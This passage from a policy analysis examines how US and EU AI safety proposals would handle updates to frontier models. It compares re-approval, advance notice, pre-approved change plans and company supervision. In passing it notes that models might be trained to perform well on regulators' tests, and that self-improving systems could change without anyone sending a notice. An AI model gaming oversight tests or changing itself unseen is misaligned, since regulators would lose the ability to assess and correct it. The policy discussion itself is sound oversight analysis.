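However, an order would have little effect on copies of the model. It would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them to break it. Anyone else who had already downloaded the weights could keep fine-tuning them.

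The bill's coverage is also likely to shrink. Its threshold is 10^26 training operations, which the Under Secretary could raise but not lower. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less compute than that to train, so the company could have updated them without publishing the reports the bill requires.

### Senate proposals in 2026

Senator Mark Warner's July bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), has no compute threshold. It instead covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that "could be modified" to do so. Officials would therefore have to consider from the start what fine-tuning might add.

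Warner's bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency access to the model, including its weights, at least 21 days before introducing it into commerce. A developer that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand over access before facing a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The access provisions do not mention changed versions. The word "introduces" suggests a single event, so a developer could argue that it had already introduced the model and did not have to give access again for an update.

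On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board and require access to models 45 days before release. He used a procedure that fails if any senator objects, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Warner will keep trying, according to *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026).

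A fixed period of this length would be hard to apply to repairs. If bringing back a repaired model had counted as a release, a 45-day access period would have delayed Fable 5's return from 1 July 2026 to at least 27 July, even if Anthropic had finished the repair on the day it withdrew the model.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a stricter system on 7 October. Under the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), a developer could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met federal safety standards. Government and independent experts would then test it continuously.

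Continuous testing would catch many updates without anyone having to decide which ones mattered. It would also help with a danger that Cantwell mentions, AI systems that improve themselves, because nobody might think to send a notice if a model changed without an employee deciding to change it. But Cantwell has not yet written a bill, so it is unclear whether an updated model would need a second audit before release. A committee aide said the penalties were also undecided, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

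In negotiations, Cruz, Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed giving the government power to block the release of certain unsafe models, while letting the company challenge the decision in federal court. They also considered a "duty of care", under which the Secretary of Commerce could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

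The two powers would treat updates differently. As with the Romney bill, it would be unclear whether a power to block a "release" covers a new version of an old model. A duty to take reasonable precautions would apply to the company at all times, so it would cover an update whether or not it counted as a release, though the Secretary might still learn of a dangerous update too late to prevent harm.

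On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, Gold (2026) described renewed arguments over how far the bill should go. According to Stan, the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts, while Cruz later spoke of a role for "independent judges".

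*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September and that Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections. There was no sign of a published text by early December. Cantwell was not part of the negotiations, but the Democrats' victory puts her in line to chair the committee from January.

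### The case for re-approval

*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, describes approval regulation as a system that makes permission depend on the results of experiments on the product. Those experiments test a particular version, so if the product changes afterwards, the results may be a poor guide to what people are using. Approving only the first version would therefore protect the public less with each update.

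Officials also cannot safely ignore small updates, which can add up even if no single one removes a safeguard or adds a dangerous ability. Suppose officials approve a model that completes 20 per cent of a test of laboratory skills, and the law requires a new review after any update that adds more than 5 points. Six updates of 4 points each would bring the model to 44 per cent without a review. Comparing each version with the last one officials reviewed, rather than with the previous version, would mostly fix this. The second update would then need a review because it would put the model 8 points above the approved version.

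The case for re-approval is strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model it has so far kept on its own servers, because it could not recall the weights if a later review found problems.

### The case against

The most obvious drawback of re-approval is delay, since many updates fix faults that people are already exploiting. This is a good argument against re-approving every update but a weaker one against re-approving some, because a faster process could cover changes that only make a model refuse more.

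The burden on reviewers is harder to avoid. At the pace of Google's launches in autumn 2026, 90-day reviews of its new models alone would have kept about seven reviews open at once. An office could limit close review to important updates, but identifying them also takes expert staff. If it chose badly, routine filings would take up time needed for the dangerous ones.

If each re-approval took months, developers would also have a reason to save up changes and release them together a few times a year. Testers would then find it harder to tell which change had caused a problem, and users would wait longer for small fixes.

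The objection that re-approval favours large firms depends on which firms the law covers. A developer that can afford to train a frontier model can usually afford to test it again. But if every smaller business that fine-tunes another company's model had to run a biological weapons evaluation, many would give up or buy a finished product from a large developer.

Carpenter and Ezell were themselves cautious about copying drug approval. They pointed out that the regulated product is hard to define in AI, and that several companies may share in making and using it. A drug is a fixed compound that its maker cannot quickly and quietly improve. Medical software is a closer comparison, and Congress found repeated applications for it burdensome enough to create an alternative.

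Leaving the rules vague also causes problems. In August 2026, the Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) criticised the administration's responses to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI as haphazard and its standards as opaque. A developer facing unpredictable intervention may delay an update as long as one facing a formal review, and the public may never learn why.

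### Options between re-approval and nothing

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act's reporting rule **require only notice** of an update. Notice doesn't delay repairs, and officials can ignore most of the reports they receive. But they may learn of a dangerous update on the day customers get it, so notice is useful mainly if someone can act on it quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary of Commerce that power in extreme cases. SB 53 has no equivalent, so California could fine a company for a missing report but could not use the law to suspend the model.

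Requiring notice a few days in advance would give officials a chance to object. Repairs could be exempt, with the notice due afterwards.

The EU's one-third rule shows that a compute threshold is easy to set but may catch few updates. A threshold based on what the model can do would track the danger better, but it would require testing every version.

Automating most of the tests would reduce that burden. A developer could run the same short set of tests on each version and submit only those that scored well above the last version officials reviewed, or that refused noticeably less often. The reviewers' workload would then depend on how much models changed rather than how often. But developers might train their models to do well on the tests, so officials would have to change the tests regularly and keep some of them secret.

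**Changes approved in advance.** Advance approval would work well for repairs and other changes to safeguards that a developer can describe beforehand. Reviewers would do more work at the start and less later. A vague plan could become a loophole, because permission to make "performance improvements" would cover almost anything. Each plan would therefore need to specify the test results that the new version must meet. Small firms might struggle to write such plans, but regulators could publish standard ones for common changes.

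**Supervision of the company.** Ball and Ramakrishnan favoured supervising companies, which they suggested identifying by something like their spending on AI research. The FRONTIER Act partly follows this idea. A supervisor that can see a company's records and systems would learn of updates, including versions that only the company's staff use, without a separate filing for each. Repairs would not have to wait for approval, and small firms would mostly be exempt.

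Much would depend on how independent the supervisors were. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers, which could make a verifier reluctant to report a profitable client. The Under Secretary could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed turned out to be unsafe, which should help. But the bill would let people injured in a catastrophe sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct.

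A law aimed at large companies would also miss some dangerous developers. The bill requires independent verification only for companies that meet both the revenue and the spending tests. A start-up that had raised $20 billion and spent most of it on training, but still had little revenue, would be exempt however often it changed its models.

Of the four options, company supervision deals best with weekly updates, because it doesn't require anyone to classify each update. It works less well when a developer publishes a model's weights, since a supervisor who objects a week later cannot undo the release. Legislators could combine supervision with a mandatory review before a developer first publishes a model's weights. Such reviews would be much rarer than updates, so even a small office could probably handle them.
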